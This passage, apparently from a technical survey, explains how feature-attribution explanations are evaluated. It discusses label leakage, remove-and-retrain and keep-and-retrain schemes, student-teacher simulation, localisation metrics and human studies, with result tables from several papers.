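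Scoring the vectors on labels the model was not trained to predict makes the predicted label less useful, although the vectors still contain it. For example, the explained model could be trained to recognise the six broad subject groups, while the nearest-neighbour vote uses the twenty topics. Even if the model always predicted the right group, a vote based only on that prediction could choose just one topic per group, so it would be right on about 6 posts in 20, or 30 per cent. The unweighted word vectors score 62 per cent on the twenty topics, so the attribution vectors would have to beat both scores. A low score would not necessarily count against the explanation, because a model trained on broad groups may not need the words that distinguish hockey from baseball.

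## Other tests that give explanations to a second model

In the nearest-neighbour test, the second classifier sees attribution scores for the posts it has to classify, which is how label leakage can raise its accuracy. Other tests give the second model something different, and some of them withhold the explanation of the test input:

| Test | What the second model receives | Does it see the explanation of the test input? |
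|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | A document's highest-scoring sentences | Yes, through the choice of sentences |
| Rule extraction | A list of phrases that scored highly across many documents | No |
| Remove and retrain | Inputs without their highest-scoring parts | Yes, through the pattern of gaps |
| Keep and retrain | Only the highest-scoring parts of each input | Yes, through the choice of parts |
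| Student and teacher | Explanations of the training inputs | No |
| Retrieval | Explanations of similar training inputs | No, only explanations of other inputs |
| Simulation with explanations | An input or question, with an explanation | Yes, or it sees one for a related question |

### Selected sentences and extracted rules

Denil and colleagues evaluated extracted sentences without asking people to mark the right ones. If the explained network still finds the right class from those sentences alone, they contain enough evidence for that class.

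A selection can meet this requirement and still mislead. Suppose a film review has six sentences of praise and five of complaint, and the network predicts "positive" with a probability of 55 per cent. The two sentences that contributed most to the positive score are both praise, so the network will probably predict "positive" again from those two alone, and with more confidence. The test wouldn't reveal that the complaints nearly changed the prediction. A good selection can also fail the test, because a network trained on whole reviews may handle two-sentence texts badly.

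Murdoch and Szlam built a simple rule-based classifier that searches a new document for phrases on a list, starting with the highest-scoring one, and predicts the class of the first phrase it finds. Their rules approximated an LSTM's output in sentiment analysis and question answering. The classifier uses only the list and the document's text, so it receives no explanation of a test document that could reveal the predicted label.

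The main weakness is that rules ignore the words around a phrase. A rule that treats "waste of time" as negative also applies to "anything but a waste of time". The LSTM may classify the longer phrase correctly, and its attribution scores may show how, but the rule omits this information. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the scores are poor or that rules based on short phrases can't capture the network's behaviour.

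### Removing inputs and retraining the model

Deleting parts of an input may lower a model's accuracy simply because the resulting text or image is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). They removed the parts of every input that an explanation method scored highest, trained the model again on the altered data, and measured its accuracy. A larger loss of accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Many popular methods did no better than removing parts at random.

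Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace these poor results to an unrealistic assumption. Let *N* be all the features of an input, *S* the features that the explanation ranks highest, and *y* the label. ROAR expects that

I(N; y) ≫ 0 before removal, and Ĩ(N∖S; y) ≈ 0 after it

where Ĩ is the mutual information in the altered data. In other words, the features that remain should tell us almost nothing about the label. But a model need not use every informative feature. If it recognises cars by their wheels, a faithful explanation highlights the wheels. After their removal, the retrained model can learn to recognise cars by their windscreens, and its accuracy stays high. ROAR then gives the explanation a bad score because the data contained evidence that the original model hadn't used.

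Negative attribution scores make the problem worse. In images of handwritten digits, a vertical stroke is strong evidence for a 1 but may count against a 7. Suppose that all of 100 images of a 1 have such a stroke, and so do 60 of 100 images of a 7. An image with the stroke then has a 60/160, or 37.5 per cent, chance of being a 7. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is high, and leaves it in the 7s, where its score is negative, so every image that still has the stroke is a 7. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result and call it the sign issue. It resembles label leakage, because the class being explained determines which parts of the image remain.

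A feature that supports the target class can still get a negative score. Suppose the target class has a score of 2 and the only other class has a score of 1, so the softmax gives the target a probability of 73 per cent. If another feature adds 0.5 to the target's score and 1 to the other's, the probability falls to 62 per cent. An explanation of the probability would therefore give that feature a negative score, while an explanation of the class score, such as the one Arras and colleagues used, would give it a positive one.

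### The corrected scheme and its results

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. In keep and retrain (KEAR), higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better explanation, and an explanation method no longer has to find every informative feature. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top features and concluded that it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues object that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which ROAR treats differently.

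Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of computation, so they developed a faster version, KAFT-C. It keeps the explained model and adjusts only its final layer to the altered images, using 10 per cent of the training data. They estimate that if KAFT-C also uses a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR.

They compared three methods on small image collections: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after the removal of 90 per cent of the features, averaged over five runs:

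| Data | Scheme | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | KEAR (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | KAFT-C (higher is better) | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT-C | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
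| STL-10 | ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 | KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10 | KAFT-C | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

With ROAR, every method did worse than random removal on all three collections. With KEAR and KAFT-C, every method did better than random, and Integrated Gradients came first each time. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 under KEAR was 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either score.

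The random column shows how much accuracy a second model can gain from its own training. Given a random tenth of each CIFAR-10 image, a retrained network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, but KAFT-C, which keeps the explained network and adjusts its final layer, reached only 19.1 per cent. Most of the retrained network's accuracy therefore came from new learning, so KAFT-C is the better guide to the model being explained.

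The new scheme can also give misleading scores. On MNIST, a network retrained on the tenth of the features that Integrated Gradients kept reached 99.0 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 99.04 per cent for whole images. Integrated Gradients may have found the right features, or the network may have learned to identify the digit from the positions of the gaps. A comparison with random removal can't rule out the second possibility, because gaps in random places carry no information about the digit. An evaluator trained on random selections, such as EVAL-X, would be a better control.

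Cai and colleagues also support their scheme by noting that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as they expect from theory. This is weak evidence, since we need such tests to find out whether methods work as well as their theory suggests. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random for a transformer called SwinT. The researchers attribute this to the method rather than the test, and give an example of how the method can fail. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the gradient is zero all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get a score of zero. Yet setting either one alone to zero would change the output from 0 to 1. They also show images in which the method gave high scores to uninformative regions, which supports their interpretation.

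### Teaching a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed a test that withholds explanations from the second model after training. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is the explained model. One student learns from inputs and the teacher's predictions, and another also gets explanations of those predictions. Both then predict the teacher's output for new inputs without explanations. The score is the simulation accuracy

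A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

or the fraction of inputs on which the student f_S and the teacher f_T agree. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students' accuracies.

The student has to predict the teacher's answer even when that answer is wrong, so, unlike in the nearest-neighbour test, an explanation that faithfully shows the teacher's mistake can raise the score.

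Pruthi and colleagues point out that an explanation listing all the teacher's weights would make the score useless, because the student could copy the teacher perfectly even though no person could understand the explanation. They therefore limited explanations to the top 10 per cent of words, a form that people can read, and used several kinds of student.

A student can use the marked words in two ways. In attention regularisation, training penalises the student if its attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word, differ from the explanation. In multitask learning, the student learns to predict both the teacher's output and the marked words.

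The teacher in the main experiment was BERT, a pretrained language model, which classified film reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Among the seven explanation methods was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the teacher's outputs for altered texts. A "trivial" explanation marked the first 10 per cent of words for a positive prediction and the next 10 per cent for a negative one. The table gives simulation accuracy in per cent for two kinds of student. The second, a BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions and has no attention weights:

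| Explanation | BERT student, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, multitask learning, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, multitask learning, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Length of the gradient | 91.6 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
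| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention weights and Integrated Gradients did best overall. The BERT student did much worse with the trivial explanation than with no explanation, although the trivial explanation would get a perfect score in some tests that show explanations at test time. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists this kind of manipulation.

With the BiLSTM and 4,000 reviews, however, random words raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the trivial explanation by 6.3, compared with 7.0 for attention weights, so most of the gain from attention weights didn't depend on marking the right words. Perhaps the extra task made a weak student's training more stable. A fair test of an explanation method compares its student with one that receives random or trivial explanations, rather than one that receives none.

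The ranking of methods was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.52 across the combinations of student and learning strategy. It averaged 0.95 when the researchers changed only settings such as the learning rate. Agreement with two existing deletion tests was lower, at 0.39. LIME came first in both deletion tests but was among the least useful methods for teaching. It learns from texts with missing words, which gives it an advantage in tests that delete words.

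The main weakness of this test is that it doesn't separate knowledge of the teacher from knowledge of the task. The teacher nearly always predicted the true label, so any explanation that marked words such as "dreadful" would help a student predict the teacher's answers, even if the teacher relied on something else. One could check this by scoring students only on reviews the teacher got wrong.

When Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with people, they included more of the model's mistakes, so that half of its predictions were wrong. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations, then asked them to predict the model's output for 20 more without explanations. Average accuracy was 68 per cent after LIME explanations, 69 per cent after attention and 75 per cent after random ones, but no difference was statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*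 (2022) cites the difference between the human and automatic results as a sign that the automatic test does not reproduce a study with people. With so few participants, though, the human result is too uncertain to contradict the automatic test's ranking.

The benefit also depends on how much the student could learn without help. In a question-answering experiment, Pruthi and colleagues measured F1, which credits partial overlap between the student's answer and the teacher's. Explanations raised F1 by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but not at all with 16,000. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which builds on this test to optimise explanations for teaching, describes leaving room for improvement by using a simpler student or giving the student only part of the teacher's training data. An explanation method can therefore appear useful or useless depending on the size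 of the student's training set.

### Human-written explanations as training data

The same tests can score human explanations. The second model learns the task from human labels, and any gain in accuracy measures how much the explanations add to those labels. Pruthi and colleagues used film reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that justified their rating. Attention regularisation raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent with 600 reviews, and by 2.9 points with 1,200. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks, with a correlation of −0.72. This suggests that the score depends on the explanations' quality, at least when the fault is missing words.

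Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, found much less benefit from human explanations written in ordinary sentences. They distinguish between using explanations as targets that the model learns to produce, as inputs, and as constraints on what the model learns. Earlier work that used written explanations as targets had found no improvement in the task itself. Using explanations of test examples as inputs would be risky because people's explanations often reveal the answer, so they had their model retrieve explanations of other examples from the training set and process them alongside the new input.

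They first tried this on an artificial task in which they controlled the explanations. Each input was a sequence of 20 integers. The first integer was an index linked to two pairs of numbers, and the second determined which pair to use. For the index 962, for instance, the label might depend on whether the sequence had more 80s than 40s. An explanation listed the index and both pairs. With 5,000 training sequences and 500 different indexes, a model without explanations was right about 62 per cent of the time, and one that retrieved explanations was right more than 98 per cent of the time. A model trained on 50,000 sequences without explanations was right only 87 per cent of the time.

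Small changes to the task removed the benefit. When the input no longer contained the index, the model couldn't learn which explanations to retrieve, and accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 per cent. Shorter explanations containing only the pair that determined the label would seem clearer to a person, but the model couldn't learn to use them and reached about 75 per cent, even with perfect retrieval.

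From these experiments, Hase and Bansal derived six conditions for retrieved explanations to help:

1. The explanation makes useful information easier to infer than it is from the input alone.
2. A feature that is easy to compute links new inputs to the right explanations.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
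5. The classifier is already good enough when the retrieval model starts to learn.
6. The retrieval model is already good enough when the classifier starts to learn.

The method then failed to help on three real datasets. One, e-SNLI, asks whether a sentence follows from another, and the other two, SemEval and TACRED, ask how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. These were the accuracies in per cent with the full training sets:

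| Dataset | Number of explanations | Without explanations | With retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 |
| SemEval | 203 | 76.94 | 76.91 |
| TACRED | 169 | 88.29 | 88.59 |

Hase and Bansal also used smaller training sets, for nine comparisons in all. Seven differences were positive, but none exceeded 0.63 points or reached statistical significance. By contrast, doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples improved the model without explanations by about 1.3 points.

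The explanations could have been good despite these results. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a baby playing with toys and the second describes a blonde baby. The explanation of why the second does not follow is "Not all babies are blonde." This explains the example well but is of little use for a sentence about football, so the third condition may fail. Pretraining may also have given RoBERTa, the model Hase and Bansal used, most of the information in the explanations, in which case the first condition fails. They couldn't determine which condition was responsible.

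The two sets of results are compatible. Pruthi and colleagues used marked passages and at most 1,200 reviews, and their gains were already shrinking as the training set grew. Hase and Bansal used written sentences and at least 5,000 training examples. A model's improvement therefore depends on how much it still had to learn and whether it could use that form of explanation, as well as on the explanation's quality.

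### What changes when the explanation is present at test time

Some researchers allow the second model to see explanations at test time and try to correct for leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They first check whether a model can predict the explained model's output from the explanation alone. This divides the examples into a leaking group and a non-leaking group. In each group, they measure how much accuracy improves when the second model gets the explanation as well as the input, and the final score is the average of the two improvements:

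LAS = ½(Δ_leaking + Δ_non-leaking)

Each group counts for half the score, however small it is, so leaking explanations can't dominate the score by being numerous. But Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high if all but one leak. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent. If the remaining explanation turns a wrong answer into a right one, its group improves by 100 percentage points, and the score is ½(10 + 100) = 55 points.

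Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared a test that shows explanations to the second model with one that withholds them. They explained three language models' answers to questions about short passages. In the first test, another language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as a judge. It saw a question, the explained model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and had to predict the model's answer to the second question. The explanation, if there was one, concerned only the first answer. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions for one of the explained models, Llama-3-8B. The last column repeats the test with a different judge:

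| Explanation of the first answer | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| The same evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |

Randomly chosen sentences raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the sentences chosen using attribution scores were more helpful. However, the judge's instructions did not include the passage, so a quoted sentence gave the judge part of the text that the explained model had read. That text may have contained the answer to the second question. The small gain from the reworded version fits this interpretation, since rewording can drop details that don't concern the first answer. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the judge.

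In the second test, Hong and Roth followed Pruthi and colleagues and trained a smaller student model to imitate the explained model. The student saw explanations in training but only the passage and question at test time. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved its predictions. The judge's and student's gains were positively correlated for step-by-step reasoning, but the correlation was weak or negative for attribution scores turned into sentences. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only six values, from three models and two related measures of accuracy. Still, the results give no reason to expect that an explanation that helps a model at test time will also improve its later predictions if used in training.

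Even with step-by-step reasoning, much of the judge's improvement came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. The gain for models that hadn't produced the reasoning was therefore about three quarters as large.

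## Applying the idea to images and tabular data

Adding up word vectors works because the vector for "orbit" means the same thing wherever the word appears in a post. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, since the same shade of grey can belong to a road or an elephant. Tables are easier because a column means the same thing in every row, but their attribution scores can reveal the model's output.

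### Why pixels cannot replace word vectors

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. If these numbers replace the word vector, the word-level construction multiplies each pixel's three numbers by the pixel's relevance and adds the results up over the image. The resulting vector has only three coordinates and roughly describes the colour of the relevant parts. A red car would be close to a red tulip and far from a white car. A greyscale image would get a single number, which scaling to length 1 turns into 1 or −1.

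One can keep the positions instead, by listing the attribution scores pixel by pixel. The distance between two images then depends on where the object lies. Suppose that each image is a row of six pixels showing either a narrow or a wide bar, and that a faultless explanation gives every pixel of the bar a score of 1:

| Image | Class | Attribution scores | Distance from A after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
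| A | Narrow | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | Narrow | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| C | Wide | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.77 |

A vote with one neighbour puts A in the wide class, although all three explanations are right.

Real digits show a similar pattern. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained three models on 20,000 MNIST images and computed SHAP scores for 5,000 others. They then used UMAP, a method that reduces long vectors to points on a flat map, to see which images had similar scores:

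| Model | Test accuracy | Map of the SHAP vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 80% | Many scattered clusters, which follow the branches of the tree |
| XGBoost, which combines many trees | 96% | Clusters by digit |
| Convolutional network | 98% | Separate clusters for 5, 7, 8 and 9, with the other digits merged |

The most accurate model had poorly separated vectors. Lin and Fukuyama think this is because the network recognises a stroke wherever it occurs, so the same stroke gives high scores to different pixels in different images. This is plausible, but error in the scores may also be part of the cause. SHAP has an efficient algorithm for trees, but for networks researchers usually estimate the scores by sampling, which is likely to be noisy with 784 pixels. UMAP can also show clusters that don't exist, so a nearest-neighbour vote on the full vectors would be better evidence.

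### Taking features from the network's hidden layers

Hidden layers of an image network offer a closer equivalent to word vectors. A late layer might divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and compute 512 numbers at each position. Some of these numbers may respond to wheels or fur anywhere in the image. Weighting each position's numbers by the position's relevance and summing over all positions gives a 512-number vector for every image, which hardly changes when the object moves.

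Some researchers already group explanations this way. *Less is More* (2024) clusters attribution maps by the network's neurons rather than by their pixels, because clustering by pixels would miss the same feature when it appeared at a different angle. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) records how relevant each hidden feature was to a prediction and looks for typical patterns of relevance within each class.

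These features are a problem for scoring because they come from the model being explained. Word2vec never used the newsgroup labels, but the hidden features of a trained image network already reflect its classes. Many networks, including the widely used ResNet family, average their last layer's features over all positions and compute the class scores directly from that average. For these networks, the unweighted mean is enough to determine the prediction, without any information from an explanation.

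A high score would then mostly measure how well the network had learned to classify. Taking the features from a separate network trained without class labels could reduce this effect. That network would play the same role as word2vec. Either way, the fair baseline is the unweighted mean of the same features.

### Nearest neighbours on attribution vectors for tables

In a table of patients, the third column might hold blood pressure. The third attribution score is then always the contribution of blood pressure, so a researcher can run a nearest-neighbour vote directly on the lists of scores.

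Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, did this for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the columns as independent within each class and add up a contribution from each. With two classes, column *m* of a row *D* contributes

ℓ_m(D) = w_m · log( p(D_m | C₁) / p(D_m | C₀) )

where w_m is the column's weight, and the fraction compares how common the value D_m is in the two classes. The column's Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, is ℓ_m minus its average over the training data. That average is the same for every row, so it cancels when one compares two rows. The distance between two rows' Shapley values is therefore exactly the distance between their contributions.

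They predicted each case's class from its single nearest neighbour on twelve public datasets, using this distance and two others based on the same classifier. Average accuracy was 83.1 per cent with Shapley values and 82.6 and 82.3 per cent with the alternatives. None of the differences was significant at the 1 per cent level under the corrected t-test with a further adjustment for multiple comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 100 per cent on a mushroom dataset to 41.5 per cent on a thyroid dataset with two classes, which is worse than random guessing. One possible reason is that their preprocessing groups similar values together, so many patients may have had identical vectors, making the choice of nearest neighbour arbitrary.

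All three distances come from the trained classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the vote was than one using the original columns, or whether it was better than the classifier's own predictions.

That second question matters because attribution scores for tables often reveal the output. The SHAP scores for a row add up to the model's output minus the baseline, which is the model's average output. If the scores are (0.5, −0.1, 0.2) and the baseline is 0.3, the output is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A second classifier doesn't need the baseline, because it is the same for every row and a cut-off on the sum of the scores works just as well.

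A nearest-neighbour vote can't add up columns, but it still benefits. If φ and φ′ are the scores for two rows *x* and *x′*, and *f* is the model's output, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |Σ_m (φ_m − φ′_m)| ≤ Σ_m |φ_m − φ′_m|

so two rows with similar scores must have similar outputs. Lemaire and Clérot prove a version of this for the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. In their experiments, the neighbours chosen by Shapley values also shared the row's predicted class more often than those chosen by the other distances. That is useful for finding cases the model treats alike, but it means that much of the vote's accuracy could come from label leakage.

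The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. Rows with scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same output but are 4 apart, because different columns produced that output. This difference is information that an attribution vector adds to the prediction.

Lin and Fukuyama generated a dataset of 1,500 rows with ten columns and three classes. Rows whose first two values were both positive mostly belonged to class 1, and rows where both were negative mostly belonged to class 2. Class 3 contained the rest, where either the first value was positive and the second negative, or the reverse. A map of the original data showed no useful clusters, but maps of the SHAP vectors showed four main clusters for each of three models, including two for class 3.

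An accuracy score would not reflect this discovery, because a vote on the three classes is equally correct whether class 3 forms one cluster or two. For the score to reflect it, the second task would have to be predicting which of the two groups a row belongs to, and in a real dataset nobody may know that such groups exist.

The clusters can also depend on which model is being explained. In data on Alzheimer's disease, the SHAP vectors for XGBoost formed many subgroups within each diagnosis, while those for a neural network formed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. The models had similar accuracies, 93 and 91 per cent, but the comparison isn't exact because the network could use only the 737 of 2,422 patients who had complete records.

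### Locating the object in an image

For images, the usual second task is to locate the object, such as a dog, that the classifier has recognised. The classifier learned from labels for whole images, which don't include the dog's position. If an attribution map still shows where the dog is, it contains information that the predicted label doesn't, so label leakage is much less of a concern than in the nearest-neighbour test.

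A simple rule turns the map into a location, so no second classifier is necessary. In the pointing game, the rule is to take the pixel with the highest score. The result is a hit if this pixel lies inside the object that human annotators marked and a miss otherwise, and accuracy is the fraction of results that are hits. For images with several objects, the usual procedure is to compute a separate map for each class present, as *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes. That paper used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, two collections of annotated photographs.

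Another rule keeps all pixels that score above a threshold and compares them with the annotators' box. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Researchers often count the object as found if the IoU is above 0.5. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also describes an energy-based pointing game, which divides the total score inside the box by the total for the whole map.

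These measures can disagree about the same map. Suppose that a dog's box covers 100 pixels. One map highlights only the 40 pixels of its head, and another highlights 150 pixels that include the whole box. If each map gives its highlighted pixels equal scores and the rest zero, the results are as follows:

| Map | IoU | Found at a threshold of 0.5? | Share of the score inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
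| Head only | 40/100 = 0.40 | No | 100% |
| Whole dog and some background | 100/150 = 0.67 | Yes | 67% |

If the classifier recognises dogs by their heads, the first map is the faithful one, but IoU gives the second a higher score. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, criticise IoU for rewarding maps that cover the whole object. They also point out that always choosing the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, because photographers tend to put their subject there. A method should therefore have to beat this centre guess, much as the document vectors had to beat the baselines.

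A more basic problem is that classifiers use the background. The same paper cites networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and saw a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and counts as a miss in the pointing game. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that such misses may be the most informative cases, because they show that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. The paper adds that the classifier's quality limits a method's score in the game, so this test too measures the model and the explanation together.

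Medical images carry the same risk. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a collection of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. A map that highlights the tumour may reassure a doctor, but a classifier trained on this collection could have relied on information outside the tumour that the map doesn't show.

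### Attribution maps follow what stands out

A map can also highlight the object for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Objects in photographs tend to have sharp edges and to differ in brightness from their surroundings, so a method that responded to edges and brightness would often highlight them.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much of an attribution map comes from such properties. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some of them in three different ways:

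| Training data | Dogs with a watermark | Cats with a watermark | Is the watermark a clue to the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | Yes |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | No |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | No |

They trained convolutional networks on each version and measured how well the networks separated the classes, using the probability that a random picture of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random picture of the other. The confounded networks scored 92 per cent on test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but 79 per cent on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 89 per cent on both. The confounded networks had therefore learned to use the watermark, so a good explanation should give the watermark more importance for them than for the balanced networks.

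The researchers explained all the networks' predictions for the same test pictures, with and without a watermark. They divided the average score per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. The result was around 1 without a watermark and around 2 with one, however the network had been trained. The table gives the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor accounted for, using only the confounded and balanced networks:

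| Method | Whether the picture has a watermark | Whether the network learned it as a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 70 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 67 | 3 |
| Edge-detection filter | 39 | 0 |

The edge filter also reacted to the watermark, even though it doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on salience, meaning how much a part of the image stands out, and very little on whether that part is informative for the task.

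A second experiment reversed the code for brightness, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. LRP-ε, the variant closest to the one in the newsgroup experiment, roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, so a pixel whose value is close to 0 gets almost no relevance, however much the network relies on it. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, adding the watermark still raised the importance of its area, probably because these methods respond more to its edges.

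The evidence that these maps react to salience is strong, but the study probably understates what they reveal about the network. The researchers discarded the signs of the scores before comparing them. In a confounded network, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while in a balanced network its positive and negative effects might cancel, and absolute values would hide that difference. Training also mattered more when the researchers compared networks trained on balanced watermarks with networks trained on none, explaining 10 to 33 per cent of the variation. The study used a single network design and default settings for each method, so the percentages may differ with other designs or settings.

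Localisation scores are especially prone to this problem. An edge filter might do well at the pointing game without explaining anything, so a researcher should include one as a control. Clark and colleagues suggest building test images in which the informative parts blend in with the rest.

### Whether automatic scores predict benefit to people

Two experiments from 2021 compared automatic scores for image explanations with what people could do with the explanations. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 people without special training. Each person saw an image with the label and confidence score a ResNet-34 network had given it, and decided whether the label was right. Most also saw one kind of explanation.

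Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation produce heatmaps of the parts that affected the network's answer. As a control, one group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object and ignores the network. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the new image, judged by distance in one of the network's hidden layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes, and on Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, with small alterations designed to fool the network:

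| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, heatmaps based on the network did not differ significantly from heatmaps that ignored it. This fits the later finding about salience, since both kinds may have just highlighted the main object. Showing similar images helped more than Grad-CAM did. On the dog images, similar images and Extremal Perturbation each led to significantly worse decisions than the confidence score alone.

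The mix of images affects these results. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 per cent for those with only the confidence score. On the dog images, with the same adjustment, people shown similar images scored highest, at 82.9 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether localisation scores predicted people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. All the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. Each correlation compares images explained by the same method, so it can show whether people did better on images with well-placed heatmaps, but can't establish whether a method with a higher average score would help people more. The correlations may also be too low, because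 each combination of image and explanation could have as few as two viewers, so the accuracy for a single image is very imprecise.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a version of the student-and-teacher test with 1,150 people as the students, who predicted a network's answers for new images without seeing explanations. There were three rounds, each with five images to study and seven to predict. The utility score is roughly the accuracy of people who had studied explanations divided by the accuracy of those who had not, averaged over the rounds, so 1 means no benefit:

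| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

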